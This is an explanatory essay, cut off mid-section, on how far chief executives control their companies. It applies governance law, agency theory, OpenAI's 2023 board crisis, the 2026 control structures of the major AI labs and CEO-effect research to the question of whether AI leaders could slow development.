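# Do Chief Executives Control Their Companies? Executive Power, Company Dynamics and the AI Race

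## What it means for a chief executive to control a company

A chief executive (CEO) is the officer whom a company's board appoints to run it and can dismiss. What a large company does also depends on its routines, lenders, customers, last year's budget and thousands of employees with plans of their own. People who study organisations are mostly less sure than newspapers that a company and its chief executive can be treated as the same thing. Newspapers tend to write that "Musk" launches a rocket or "Zuckerberg" buys a rival. Researchers have tried to measure how much chief executives decide, but the answer also depends on what "control" means, and people who disagree about chief executives are often using the word differently.

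In *An easy coordination problem?*, a blog post of 7 April 2026, Katja Grace asked why four leaders who call AI a huge and imminent risk do not simply agree to stop building more dangerous versions of it. The four were Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk, whose AI company xAI is now part of SpaceX. In the online discussion of the post, one reader replied that chief executives do not really control their companies in the way they like others to imagine, and that companies are "partially autonomous".

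Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that all four men endorsed a slower pace of development within nine hours on 12 September. David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. In July, 1,134 employees of AI companies, including Amodei, had asked the US government to help develop ways of pacing AI. Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, wrote that month, "It is their company. They could just stop," according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*.

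According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), the people who signed that letter accepted that no single lab can risk slowing down alone. Unlike that answer, which is about rivals, the reply about autonomy concerns the inside of a company and would matter even if the company had no rivals.

### Who answers to whom

In law, authority in a company starts with the shareholders, who own it and elect a board of directors. The board appoints the chief executive and approves the largest decisions. The chief executive picks the other officers, such as the heads of finance and technology, and they run everything else through the managers below them. At each step, people delegate decisions they lack the time or knowledge to make, and keep the right to take them back.

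When Sundar Pichai became chief executive of Alphabet, Google's parent company, in December 2019, he could give orders to all its employees but had very little say over who sat on its board. The founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, kept control of the board through shares with extra votes. According to Axios' *The CEO's boss* (2019), Page's $51.8 billion of shares carried an average of five votes each, while Pichai's $103 million carried 0.07. Google employees who walked out in 2018 had demanded a representative on the board. Pichai could not grant that as head of Google, and Axios thought it unclear whether he could as head of Alphabet.

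A chief executive's authority also weakens as orders pass down through the company. In *The cybernetic CEO*, Sloan (2025) describes a chief executive who wants to change a business process and has to relay the command through chains of people. Each of them must work out what the order means for their own work, and a few will think it is a bad idea. Sloan expects AI agents, programs that carry out tasks by themselves, to give leaders far tighter control over their teams. This forecast is plausible, since an agent could do directly what now takes several layers of managers.

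Control also depends on people's cooperation. The newsletter Capital Gains retells stories from a book about investors who bought profitable companies and found that they owned very little. In one kind of story, the chief executive sends all the company's cash to an offshore account and disappears. The investors had the shares and the votes but not control, which Capital Gains describes as partly a set of legal norms and partly a web of social relations.

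An AI lab is a company, or a division of one, that develops the most capable AI models. OpenAI and Anthropic are companies with their own boards. Google DeepMind is a division of Google, so whoever runs it has superiors inside the company as well as a board above them. According to ETV Bharat's *Google-Parent Alphabet Shakes Up AI Division, Demis Hassabis Becomes Company's Chief Scientist* (2026), Hassabis stopped running DeepMind in August 2026, when he became its chair and Alphabet's chief scientist, and the engineer Koray Kavukcuoglu took over its operations, including the development of the Gemini models.

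Much of a lab's work goes into training runs, in which computers gradually adjust the millions or billions of numbers that make up a model until its output improves. A large run can occupy many thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. It usually includes or is followed by reinforcement learning, which Hindustan Times' *Making AI safer is not impossible* describes as giving the model a battery of tasks and rewarding it for doing them well. To slow a lab down, its leader would have to postpone these runs, shrink them, or keep the finished models from customers, while still paying for the chips and salaries.

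### Two questions

In the sense that matters here, a chief executive controls an outcome when two conditions hold. The company would act differently if the chief executive wanted it to, and the chief executive would stay in the job long enough for the change to last.

The comparison is easy to get wrong because it is with something that did not happen. Suppose a carmaker opens a factory in Spain and its chief executive cuts the ribbon. If the board and the head of the European division had agreed to build the factory and would have gone ahead over her objections, she did not control that decision, despite the ceremony. But she may control many things she never gives an order about, because her staff guess what she wants and act on it.

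The definition also applies to one outcome at a time. A car company's chief executive may control where the company builds its factories but have almost no influence over the price of its cars. So the question of whether Altman controls OpenAI has a separate answer for each outcome that somebody might want him to change.

Control depends partly on formal authority, the right to give an order, and partly on influence, the ability to get people to act on one's wishes with or without that right. When Hassabis endorsed a slower pace in September 2026, it was Kavukcuoglu who oversaw Gemini. Hassabis may well have had the influence to slow it down, but his title did not guarantee that. Authority and influence diverged publicly at Meta in July, when its chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, signed the staff letter on pacing on the same day that its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, attacked rival labs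 for their talk of doom, as The Next Web noted.

Sinofsky's remark is about formal authority, and he is largely right about that. Boston 25 News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* likewise says that the leading AI startups could "in theory" slow their models at any time, but lists competition, profit and President Trump's opposition among the obstacles. Sacks's claim that the labs need nobody's approval holds for one lab acting alone, but Amodei argues that several acting together would need a waiver from competition law. Neither Sinofsky nor Sacks addresses the question of survival.

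Controlling what a company does is also different from controlling its results. An oil company's profits follow the price of crude whoever runs it, but its chief executive may decide whether it drills in the Arctic. So a finding that leaders make little difference to profits would not show that they make little difference to what companies do, which is what matters for a slowdown in AI.

Stopping a project is usually easier than redirecting a company. To stop a project, a leader mostly has to withhold money or a signature. To redirect a company, many people have to work out what the new direction involves and then become good at it. Ribbonfarm's *CEOs Don't Steer* (2017), an essay on management, treats this as the nature of the job. In its account, chief executives accelerate when they can and brake when they must, while specialists further down do the steering. The essay calculates that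 if a manoeuvre takes four turns and each has an even chance of going right, the manoeuvre succeeds one time in 16. The odds are made up, and the calculation leaves out correcting mistakes partway through, which managers do all the time, but the difference between stopping and redirecting doesn't depend on it.

A leader must also stay in office long enough for a change to last, and how long that is depends on how hard the change is to undo. A leader who publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it up, needs to keep the job only until outsiders have copied the file. A pause in training is much easier to undo, since a successor can end it with one instruction. On this definition, a chief executive with equal authority over both would have more control over the release than over the pause.

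### Four test cases

Some chief executives have the title but little power. Fortune (2023) described companies whose former leader never quite steps away, including family firms in which the handover to the next generation is more ceremonial than practical. In other companies, activist investors, large shareholders or even employees hold the power. A figurehead may keep the post for decades, but does not control the company if it would do the same things whatever the figurehead wanted.

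It is harder to tell whether a leader has control when everyone obeys her but she only orders what the company would have done anyway. The head of an AI lab might approve a larger training run every year, and every year the run starts on time. That record is consistent with her having complete control or none, because nobody has seen what happens when she withholds approval. She has control only if the company would have obeyed a refusal, and she may not know whether it would have. This is a serious problem for inferring control from a company's history, since heads of growing companies seldom give orders that would limit growth.

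A leader who can halt a project but cannot choose the next one still controls whether that project continues. That might be enough for Grace's purposes, because she has a stop in mind. But how much control the leader has depends on how the outcome is described. If the leader cancels a model and its chips and researchers move to a similar project under another name, the leader controlled whether that run happened but not how fast the lab moved.

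Finally, a leader's staff may obey her once, stopping work on a project, before her board dismisses her. She changed what the company did, but whether she controlled the outcome depends on what happens next. If her successor restarts the work within a month, she only caused a delay, which may be worth something but is not control. If the team has scattered by then and the work cannot resume, the change has outlasted her and she did control it, though she lost her job. A leader who expects to be dismissed will probably never give the order, so from outside she will look just like a leader who only orders what the company was going to do anyway.

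### What "partially autonomous" could mean

The reply to Grace can carry at least three claims, and they call for different evidence.

Saying that a chief executive does not control a company may mean that nobody steers the company as a whole, even though people throughout it make decisions. A Ribbonfarm essay describes companies as steered at every level except the top, and predicts that without someone to hold the course, the whole will wander. In a milder version, the company need not be disordered. Suppose the head of an insurer sets a target for the cost of handling a claim. One team lengthens a form and another closes a phone line. Managers keep whatever lowers the cost and reverse whatever raises it, and after a few years making a claim is miserable, though no one chose that. The chief executive could drop the target, but she would first have to notice its effect on customers.

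Saying that a chief executive does not control a company may mean that the company has aims of its own, such as growth or survival, which it pursues whatever its members want. Philosophers who take this literally speak of group agents. This differs from the idea that nobody steers the company, and the difference should show after a leader pushes it off course. A company that nobody steers should stay on the new course or drift elsewhere, while a company with aims should return to the old one. For example, a cancelled project might come back under another budget heading, or an order might gather so many exceptions that it no longer has any effect. Even then, one would have to rule out the simpler explanation that many employees each had their own reasons to want the project back.

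Or it may mean that the company picks leaders who suit it, so people who would want to stop do not get the job or do not keep it. A Ribbonfarm essay argues that a company that has to change direction changes its chief executive, citing Uber's appointment of Dara Khosrowshahi. The essay offers examples but no data, and its thesis is hard to disprove. It counts a new leader's choice of course as "aiming" and allows that leaders may steer when their jobs are already at risk, so almost any chief executive's career would fit.

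Unlike the others, this last claim is compatible with full control. A leader whom a board chose for her love of growth might be able to halt the company but never want to. The difference has practical consequences for Grace's question. If nobody steers, winning over Altman or Amodei would achieve little, because any order they gave would lose its effect as it passed down through the company. If the labs have aims of their own, the order would work for a while and then lose its effect. If the labs select their leaders, persuading someone already in office could work, and the resistance would come from the people with the power to replace them.

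## Who can remove a chief executive

A chief executive who orders her company to slow down has to keep her job while the order takes effect. Formally, shareholders, through the directors they elect, decide whether she keeps it. Scholars have doubted for almost a century that shareholders have this power in practice.

### Owners and managers

In *The Modern Corporation and Private Property* (1932), the lawyer Adolf Berle and the economist Gardiner Means made the classic case that managers can control a company. They asked who could in practice choose the board of each of the 200 largest American companies outside banking. In some companies it was a family with most of the shares, and in others a small group that owned much less but kept control through a legal device, such as selling non-voting shares to the public. In 44% of the companies, which held 58% of the combined wealth, no owner had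 a large enough stake to choose the board. The biggest shareholder of the Pennsylvania Railroad, for example, owned less than 1% of it. Berle and Means concluded that the managers were in charge of these companies.

When a company's stock is spread among many small shareholders, the managers' control depends on the proxy form. Each shareholder receives this form before the annual meeting and can use it to hand her vote to a committee that the current managers choose. Someone with a thousandth of the stock gains almost nothing by studying the candidates. If she wanted to run rivals against them, she would pay for the campaign herself and share any benefit with all the other shareholders. So most people sign the form or throw it away, and the directors owe their seats to the managers they are supposed to supervise. Berle and Means called this the separation of ownership from control.

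In *Theory of the Firm* (1976), Michael Jensen and William Meckling studied how owners restrain managers. They started from the agency relationship, in which one person (the principal) engages another (the agent) to act for her and lets the agent make some of the decisions. Suppose a founder who owns a whole firm spends $100,000 of its money on a private jet. She bears the full cost. If she sells 80% of the shares and stays on as manager, the same jet costs her $20,000 and the other owners $80,000, so she will probably fly more. But buyers can anticipate this and will pay less for the shares. The founder therefore has her own reasons to accept an auditor or a contract that limits her spending.

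Jensen and Meckling defined agency costs as the sum of what owners spend watching the manager, what the manager spends to guarantee her good behaviour, and the value owners still lose because her decisions aren't the best ones for them. Owners put up with some loss because preventing all of it would cost more than it saved.

If Berle and Means are right and the shares are widely scattered, a chief executive who slows her company down for reasons of conscience might well get away with it. If owners have the tools that Jensen and Meckling describe, they will notice the missing profits and use those tools. Large funds have since gathered many small holdings into big ones, which makes it easier for owners to act together. But founders have also revived the legal devices of the 1920s. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports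 that 41% of American companies that listed in 2025 had more than one class of stock, against about 10% over the previous 45 years. Such classes usually let insiders keep most of the votes after selling most of the company.

Ivey Business Journal's *Governing CEOs Amid Disruption* objects to agency theory's tendency to treat a powerful manager as inherently a problem. It notes that Amazon's board backed Jeff Bezos through years of negligible profit, and that the spending the board tolerated produced Amazon's lucrative cloud business. The article contrasts Bezos with Adam Neumann of the office-rental company WeWork, who had comparable power through super-voting shares and a loyal board, and spent extravagantly. Neumann's shares still carried most of the votes in 2019, but the company needed new money, and he resigned when investors balked at its planned share listing.

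### Owned and borrowed power

The essayist Samo Burja's distinction between owned and borrowed power fits Neumann's case. Owned power is what other people cannot easily take away, such as a talent for persuasion. Borrowed power, such as a job one can be fired from, lasts only while those who granted it approve. Burja says Julius Caesar conquered Gaul to win the allegiance of his legion, which gave him owned power to bring back to Rome. Burja also thinks people need some owned power to rise in a system of borrowed power, so most leaders have both.

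One reply to Grace's post about the four AI leaders used this distinction to explain why they do not stop. It argued that Altman, Amodei and Hassabis have borrowed power, which may depend on continued progress in AI. Musk has more control in the short run because he owns more of his companies. In the long run he also needs capital, which investors supply because they expect growth, though not only from AI. If this is right, three of the four could agree to stop and then lose the power to keep the agreement.

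The description suits Hassabis best, because he has been an employee of Google or its parent company ever since Google bought DeepMind. For Altman and Amodei, it doesn't specify who lends them their power. A board, a bank and a staff can each withdraw their support, and they may disagree about when to do so. Followers' loyalty is also hard to classify. Caesar's power over his soldiers was his own in relation to the Senate, but he borrowed it from the soldiers themselves, who could have deserted. Staff loyalty was similarly decisive at OpenAI in November 2023, when the board dismissed Altman but he returned within days after most employees threatened to leave.

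### Five days at OpenAI

OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and in 2023 the nonprofit's board still controlled the whole organization, including the subsidiary that took investors' money. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion but had no seat on the board. The directors did not answer to shareholders, and their legal duty was to the nonprofit's charitable purpose. The six directors were Altman; Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president and the board's chair; Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist; and three outsiders, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. A majority of four could dismiss the chief executive.

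On Friday 17 November, Sutskever and the three outsiders dismissed Altman over a video call. They announced that he had not been "consistently candid" with them and gave few details. They also removed Brockman as chair, and he resigned the same day. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. Microsoft learned of the decision only shortly before the public did.

Over the weekend, investors and senior staff pressed the directors to take Altman back. On Sunday he went to the office to negotiate, but the two sides could not agree on who should sit on the board. That night the directors appointed a second interim chief executive, Emmett Shear, who used to run the video site Twitch. Within hours Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research group at Microsoft.

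On Monday OpenAI employees published a letter in which they threatened to leave for Microsoft unless the directors reinstated Altman and resigned. More than 700 of about 770 employees eventually signed. Sutskever signed three days after voting for the dismissal. The threat was credible because Microsoft had promised a position to every OpenAI employee, as the Harvard Law Review noted in *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025).

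Late on Tuesday 21 November, the sides reached a deal that brought Altman back as chief executive under a new board. Bret Taylor, a technology executive, became chair, joined by the economist Larry Summers and D'Angelo, the only old director who stayed. Altman regained his board seat in March 2024. According to *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), an independent review found that a breakdown in trust, not concern about AI safety, had prompted the dismissal. Toner had said that the directors' aim was to make OpenAI better able to achieve its mission. Both accounts could be true, since directors who distrust a chief executive will also doubt what he tells them about safety.

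Economist Writing Every Day's *OpenAI, IZA, and The Limits of Formal Power* argues that the episode shows a board's actual power can be much weaker than its power on paper. That is fair, but the board did use its legal power to remove Altman on Friday afternoon, and no court reinstated him. The directors gave way because they would otherwise have been governing a company with almost no employees. OpenAI also relied on Microsoft for computers, and Altman had once told an interviewer that its work would be effectively paralysed if Microsoft cut it off.

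The directors who fired Altman lost to a coalition of staff, investors and Altman himself, so his return does not prove that a popular chief executive is stronger than his board. Had he announced that November that OpenAI would stop training new models, much of that coalition might have opposed him. Investors would have had good reason to back a replacement, and employees who wanted to build models could have taken the same jobs at Microsoft. Nothing that happened in those five days shows that he could have beaten them. If anything, the episode should worry a leader who wants to slow down, because it shows how quickly staff and investors can overrule the people formally in charge.

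It is only one case, though, and some of it was avoidable. The directors barely explained their decision, and they appointed two interim chief executives in three days. A board that published its reasons might have kept enough of the staff to hold out. It is also possible, though untested, that Altman's employees would have followed him into a slowdown, out of loyalty or because they shared his worries.

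### Who can dismiss the leaders now

The rules have changed a good deal since then. OpenAI restructured in October 2025, xAI became part of SpaceX, and SpaceX and Anthropic have listed their shares. The table shows the rules as of late 2026.

| AI lab | Leader | Who can dismiss the leader | Who stands behind them |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Sam Altman, chief executive | The board of the commercial company | The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation, which appoints and removes every director |
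| Anthropic | Dario Amodei, chief executive | The board, with seven directors | A trust, which picks four directors, and the co-founders, whose votes decide the other three |
| Google DeepMind | Koray Kavukcuoglu, who runs its operations, with Demis Hassabis as chair | Their superiors at Alphabet, under Sundar Pichai | Alphabet's board, which Larry Page and Sergey Brin control through their votes |
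| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg, chief executive | The board, in form | Zuckerberg, through super-voting shares |
| xAI | Elon Musk, chief executive of its parent, SpaceX | Holders of SpaceX's class B shares | Musk, who holds about 94% of those shares |

Musk has the most secure position. *Only Elon Musk can fire Elon Musk from SpaceX, filing shows* (Wang and Binnie, 2026) quotes the Harvard law professor Lucian Bebchuk on what is unusual about SpaceX's plans. A controlling shareholder normally leaves dismissal to the board and relies on the power to replace the board. At SpaceX, only the holders of class B shares, which carry ten votes each, can remove Musk.

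Mint's *How SpaceX’s IPO cements Elon Musk’s grip on the company* reports that Musk has about 85% of the votes at SpaceX. Unhappy shareholders cannot easily sue either, because Texas law lets SpaceX block suits by groups with less than 3% of the stock. A 3% stake would be worth about $45 billion at the expected valuation of $1.5 trillion. Musk has less control of Tesla, and he told investors in 2025 that he wanted more, but "not so much control that I can't be thrown out if I go crazy".

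Zuckerberg has the more usual kind of protection. Meta's directors could vote to dismiss him, but he could then replace them. That power protects him from shareholders but from little else. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*, Meta pushed back for years against shareholders who raised children's safety at its annual meetings. In August 2026 the company agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns over the same subject. The executives who run AI research under Zuckerberg at Meta and Musk at xAI, like Kavukcuoglu at Google DeepMind, have only the power their superiors give them. Those superiors can replace them without asking shareholders.

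Anthropic has the most elaborate arrangement. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document it filed before selling shares to the public, describes a Long-Term Benefit Trust whose trustees have no financial interest in the company. The trustees elect and remove a majority of the directors through a special class of stock. The seven co-founders hold another special share through a separate company. That share carries 50.1% of the votes on most other matters, including the election of the remaining directors. Lichtenberg adds that its votes are cast the way the public votes unless most of the founders agree on how to use them. The share disappears once the company holding it has had fewer than three of the founders in it for 90 days.

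Amodei cannot protect himself with votes as Musk can. He is one of seven founders, and even with all seven behind him he could influence only three of the seven board seats. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out that the trust cannot dismiss him directly, but its four directors could outvote the other three if they agreed among themselves. Stokel-Walker says that the founders helped select the first trustees, which could make the trustees faithful to the company's mission or reluctant to confront its founders. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Daniela Amodei, the president and Dario's sister, also sits on the committee that handles board nominations. Nasdaq's rules would normally require independent directors on that committee, but they exempt companies under a controlling holder such as the trust.

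Who can legally remove OpenAI's chief executive is a simpler question than it was in 2023, though the answer is not very different. The foundation owns 26% of the commercial company, and an agreement with California's attorney general confirms its right to appoint and remove all the directors. Whitehead, in *The IPO wave will enshrine the AI gods’ control over the future*, observes that many of the same people sit on both boards, and that many of them arrived after Altman's reinstatement. But Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, sits only on the foundation's board, and Paul Christiano, who joined that board in September 2026, attends the commercial board without a vote.

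As an outsider, Musk sued to remove Altman and undo OpenAI's conversion into a for-profit business. According to WPXI's *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*, a judge dismissed the case after a jury found in May 2026 that Musk had filed it too late. The dismissal left open whether a court would remove the head of an AI lab for abandoning its mission. It also cleared the way for a share listing, and OpenAI filed confidential papers for one in June.

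On paper, the people who can remove Altman and Amodei should be unusually sympathetic to a chief executive who wants to slow down. OpenAI and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations, so their directors must weigh a stated public purpose against the shareholders' financial interests. Anthropic has warned investors that it may delay or abandon profitable opportunities. According to Stokel-Walker, OpenAI's safety committee can halt the release of a model even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. No comparable rule obliges Altman to release a model he would rather hold back.

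But the directors of 2023 were even freer from investors than these, and they lost within a week. Even if a leader slowed down with the full approval of the trust or the foundation, employees could still leave, and suppliers could charge more or stop supplying.

### Why safeguards erode

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* takes its title from the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales, who in 2017 described how a listed company loses its good intentions. Suppose a company runs a clean factory, and a bidder offers to buy the company and make the factory dirty because that would earn more. Each shareholder might prefer the factory to stay clean, but her small holding will hardly affect the result, so she does not feel responsible for it and accepts the higher price. The directors foresee this and make the factory dirty themselves to keep control of the company. Hart and Zingales thought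 this would happen even without a bidder, because directors believe the law obliges them to maximise the value of the shares.

The proposed remedies take power away from shareholders. A founder can write clean conduct into the company's charter, keep shares with extra votes, or install a board like that of a charitable foundation. OpenAI and Anthropic adopted versions of these remedies, but the Harvard Law Review piece argues that they defended themselves against the wrong people. Neither had many ordinary shareholders at the time, but both had employees and suppliers with large stakes in future profits, whom the piece calls "superstakeholders". Like disappointed investors, superstakeholders can sell their stakes, but they can also withhold work or computing power that the company cannot replace.

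The companies had little choice but to create this group. A young company cannot pay the market price for scarce researchers and chips entirely in cash, and banks are reluctant to lend to it, so it pays partly in shares. Employees on a fixed salary have reason to prefer a steady company that will still employ them in five years, but holding shares that might make them rich gives them more reason to favour a gamble. According to the piece, OpenAI's valuation rose from $29 billion to $80 billion in the year to February 2024. During the crisis, outside investors were pulling out of a deal to buy employees' shares, so Altman's removal threatened the staff's savings as well as their work.

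The law does little to enforce a company's public purpose. A public benefit corporation must balance several interests, but courts rarely second-guess how its directors do so. In Delaware, only shareholders with at least 2% of the shares, or $2 million worth, can sue over its public purpose. Anthropic's trust has a similar gap. The company and some large stockholders can sue the trustees, but stockholders are unlikely to sue them for allowing something dangerous and profitable.

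One remedy the piece considers is to pay staff more when the company meets safety goals, but someone has to measure safety, and a danger that appears in 15 years will not affect shares that vest in three. Alternatively, the company could borrow on terms that penalise it for abandoning its mission, and use the money to pay people in cash. For example, the debt might turn into shares if the founders change course, which would dilute the holdings of everyone who pushed them to. This would work only if enough lenders cared about the mission to cover the enormous costs of AI. The piece concludes that people who take the dangers seriously should not leave them to private arrangements between companies and their investors.

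The account of superstakeholders fits the facts of 2023, but it is partly guesswork, as acknowledged in the piece. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how many of the 700 signed because of their shares. Some may have admired Altman, feared for their jobs or disliked a board that would not explain itself. The review's finding about trust also makes it harder to treat the dismissal as a contest between safety and profit.

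Later events support the argument only in part. Business Standard's *OpenAI drops 'safely' from mission as new structure tests AI's loyalties* describes a $6.6 billion funding round in late 2024 that would have turned into debt unless OpenAI adopted a more conventional structure, without caps on investors' profits. OpenAI did so the following year, and the word "safely" disappeared from the mission statement in its tax filing. These changes are what drift would look like, but two attorneys general had to agree to the new structure, and the foundation kept its power over the board, so investors got uncapped returns but not the right to choose directors.

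Anthropic's listing brings in the scattered shareholders whom Hart and Zingales had in mind, but the company has left them almost powerless. Its employees get a special class of stock, which Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) describes as a tie-breaker on some issues. They can also still resign, a threat that worked at OpenAI in 2023.

### When the chief executive asks the board less

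Even a board with secure legal power can act only on what it knows, and it learns most of that from the chief executive. The directors publicly complained that Altman had not been consistently candid with them. *Artificial Intelligence in the Boardroom* (Ferreira and Li, 2026) presents a mathematical model in which AI makes this problem worse.

A chief executive in the model puts effort into looking for a deal. The deal's difficulty, *x*, and her knowledge, *z*, are random numbers between 0 and 1 that nobody can observe. Working alone, she assesses the deal correctly if *x* ≤ *z*, which happens half the time. If she can't assess it herself, she can ask the board for help. In Ferreira and Li's earlier draft, the board can solve any problem, but helping distracts it from routine duties and sometimes destroys as much value as it creates.

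A chief executive who asks the directors for help suggests to them that she knows too little, and they may replace her. If the owners choose a very strict board, she will keep her difficulties to herself and deals will go wrong. The owners therefore do better with a somewhat friendly board, because she will tell it about bad deals, even though it will sometimes keep her when a better candidate is available.

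AI enters the model in two ways. As a tool, it multiplies the chief executive's knowledge by a number α, so she succeeds whenever *x* ≤ α*z*. As a coworker, it solves any problem with *x* ≤ √κ by itself, where κ is a number between 0 and 1. The model uses a square root because she brings the AI the problems she could not solve, which are harder than average. If κ is 0.49, the AI can solve 70% of all problems but only 49% of the ones she could not solve.

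A capable coworker gives the chief executive someone she can consult easily and privately without being reported to the board, so she has less reason to confess to its members. To get her to talk to them again, the owners have to make the board even friendlier. She is then less likely to lose her job, and the owners can pay her less. In the model, the pay cut exactly cancels the benefit of the extra security, so she is no better off. The company is worth less because it keeps more people it should replace.

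Using AI as a tool also leads to weaker monitoring by the board. AI makes the chief executive more productive, so the owners can pay her less and still get her to look for deals. But lower pay also gives her less reason to share problems with the board, and the owners respond by relaxing the monitoring. In this case the company can still gain overall, because she makes better decisions. Giving the directors AI as well reduces the effect on monitoring, but reverses it only if AI improves their skills much more than the chief executive's.

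Ferreira and Li cite some evidence for the assumptions. One survey found that top executives' use of AI grew by more than half in 2025, and that chief executives used it more often than other executives. In a series of experiments, people who could see an AI's answer largely stopped saying "I don't know". They answered more questions, were right less often and became more confident. This fits the idea that people admit ignorance less when they have an AI available, but the participants were not executives with jobs to protect. Nobody has yet shown that AI has made boards friendlier.

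The model also assumes that controlling shareholders are separate from the chief executive and choose how strict the board should be. At SpaceX and Meta, the controlling shareholder is the chief executive. At OpenAI and Anthropic, a foundation and a trust, respectively, choose most or all of the directors, for purposes other than profit. So the prediction about board friendliness does not apply directly to the labs. The earlier step, in which a chief executive with a good private adviser tells her directors less, requires only that the board can dismiss her. Altman's and Amodei's boards can dismiss them, and both men can consult their companies' strongest AI models before their public release.

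## How much of a company's results its chief executive explains

A chief executive who is safe in her job may still make little difference to how well her company performs. In 1972 the sociologists Stanley Lieberson and James O'Connor tried to measure the difference leaders make by comparing the results of large companies in 13 industries under successive leaders over 20 years. Researchers have argued about the answer ever since. One pair has estimated that chief executives account for more than a third of the differences in company performance, while another researcher can hardly distinguish their influence from chance.

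Researchers dispute the size of the CEO effect, the share of the differences in company performance that they can attribute statistically to who the chief executive is. A CEO effect of 15% means that 15% of the variation in profit across many companies and years is associated with who was in charge, not that the chief executive produced 15% of the profit. The effect would be zero if every company had an equally brilliant leader.

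### Dividing up the differences

Many studies measure a company's results by its return on assets, which is its yearly profit divided by the value of what it owns. Researchers collect thousands of "firm-years", each of which is one company's figure for one year. To measure how widely the figures spread, they calculate the variance, which is the average of the squared distances between each figure and the mean. They then divide the variance among possible causes, which is called variance decomposition.

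Suppose the average return in a sample is 5%, and a steelmaker earned 8% in 2003. Researchers start with the calendar year. If companies in general earned 4% in 2003, the year accounts for minus one point. If steelmakers usually earn two points less than other companies, the industry accounts for minus two. This steelmaker normally earns three points more than its industry, so the company accounts for plus three. Together, these give an expected return of 5%. Over the tenure of the chief executive in charge in 2003, the company averaged one point more than expected, so she gets credit for one point. The last two points are unexplained. Researchers do this for every company and year at once, and calculate how much of the variance in returns each step accounts for.

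In 2007, Craig Crossland and Donald Hambrick attributed 3.6% of the variance in American companies' return on assets to the year, 11.8% to the industry, 19.1% to the company and 13.4% to the chief executive, leaving about 52% unexplained. Quigley and Graffin (2017), in *Reaffirming the CEO Effect Is Significant and Much Larger Than Chance*, present this split as typical of the field and put the most common estimates of the CEO effect near 15%.

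The order of the steps greatly affects the result. If a company has had three good chief executives in a row, its average is high, but researchers usually credit that average to the company before they estimate the effect of its leaders. Each of the three is then judged only against the other two. When Quigley and Graffin put the chief executives first in their own data, the CEO effect rose from 18% to 52.8%. Much of that increase is spurious, because most chief executives lead only one company and their averages include everything else about it. The usual order is more cautious, but neither order can show whether good leaders made a company strong or joined it because it already was.

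The estimate also depends on the benchmark. Wernicke, Sajko and Boone (2022), in *How Much Influence Do CEOs Have on Company Actions and Outcomes?*, give the example of a company that scores 5 under one chief executive, 10 under the next and 12 under a third. The second chief executive added one point compared with the company's average of 9, but five compared with her predecessor. Hambrick and Quigley (2014) argued for comparing chief executives with their predecessors, since it makes little sense to judge a leader by what her successors did. Using that benchmark and a measure of industry conditions each year, they found a CEO effect of 38.5% on return on assets, far above the usual figure. The weakness of their method is that if a company was already recovering when a chief executive arrived, she will appear to have caused the recovery.

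### Sixty years of chief executives

Quigley and Hambrick (2015), in *Has the “CEO Effect” Increased in Recent Decades?*, asked whether American chief executives had become more important or only more famous. Their data covered 18,467 firm-years from 1,015 companies and 2,732 chief executives between 1950 and 2009. For the early decades, they had to search old newspapers to find out who was in charge, because companies rarely used the title of chief executive. The table shows how they divided the variance in return on sales, the profit a company makes on each dollar of revenue.

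| Share of variance in return on sales | 1950–69 | 1970–89 | 1990–2009 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year | 3.1% | 1.7% | 1.8% |
| Industry | 38.7% | 10.2% | 3.7% |
| Company | 41.8% | 34.6% | 33.7% |
| Chief executive | 4.1% | 10.9% | 16.2% |
| Unexplained | 12.3% | 42.6% | 44.7% |

In the 1950s and 1960s, the industry and the company together accounted for about 80% of the differences in return on sales. By the last period studied, they accounted for less than 40%, and the chief executive's share had quadrupled. That share also rose for return on assets and for the stock market's valuation of the company, though less steeply.

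Quigley and Hambrick suggest some reasons but don't test them. From the late 1970s, investors pressed executives to maximise returns, which required bigger risks than steady growth had. Technology and foreign competition made markets change faster, so a leader's good or bad judgement mattered more. Executives also had more options, such as foreign markets, outsourcing and alliances with other companies. But the table also shows how a myth of the great leader could grow, because as the obvious causes of success explained less, people could more easily credit or blame the chief executive.

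Shareholders behaved as if chief executives had come to matter more. *Shareholder Perceptions of the Changing Impact of CEOs* (Quigley, Crossland and Campbell, 2017) examined 240 sudden deaths of American chief executives in office and measured how far the share price then moved beyond what the overall market would predict. By the third day after the death, the average movement, up or down, was 3.02% for deaths between 1950 and 1969 and 7.89% for those between 1990 and 2009. The price rose in 100 of the 240 cases, which suggests that shareholders expected a replacement to do better.

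Investors often see ordinary departures coming, but a chief executive's sudden death surprises them, so the share price reaction is easier to interpret. It also allows for the possibility that chief executives are interchangeable, since the price should barely move if the successor will do the same. But the reaction reflects what shareholders believe about the chief executive's importance, and press coverage may shape those beliefs.

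### Luck that looks like skill

Markus Fitza, a management scholar, argued in 2014 that researchers were crediting chief executives with results that were due to chance. According to Carrier Management (2015), he put their average tenure at only four years, which may be too short for good and bad luck to even out. Similarly, if a hundred people each roll a die four times, few will average exactly 3.5, and an analyst who credits each person with their own average will find that some seem skilled at rolling dice.

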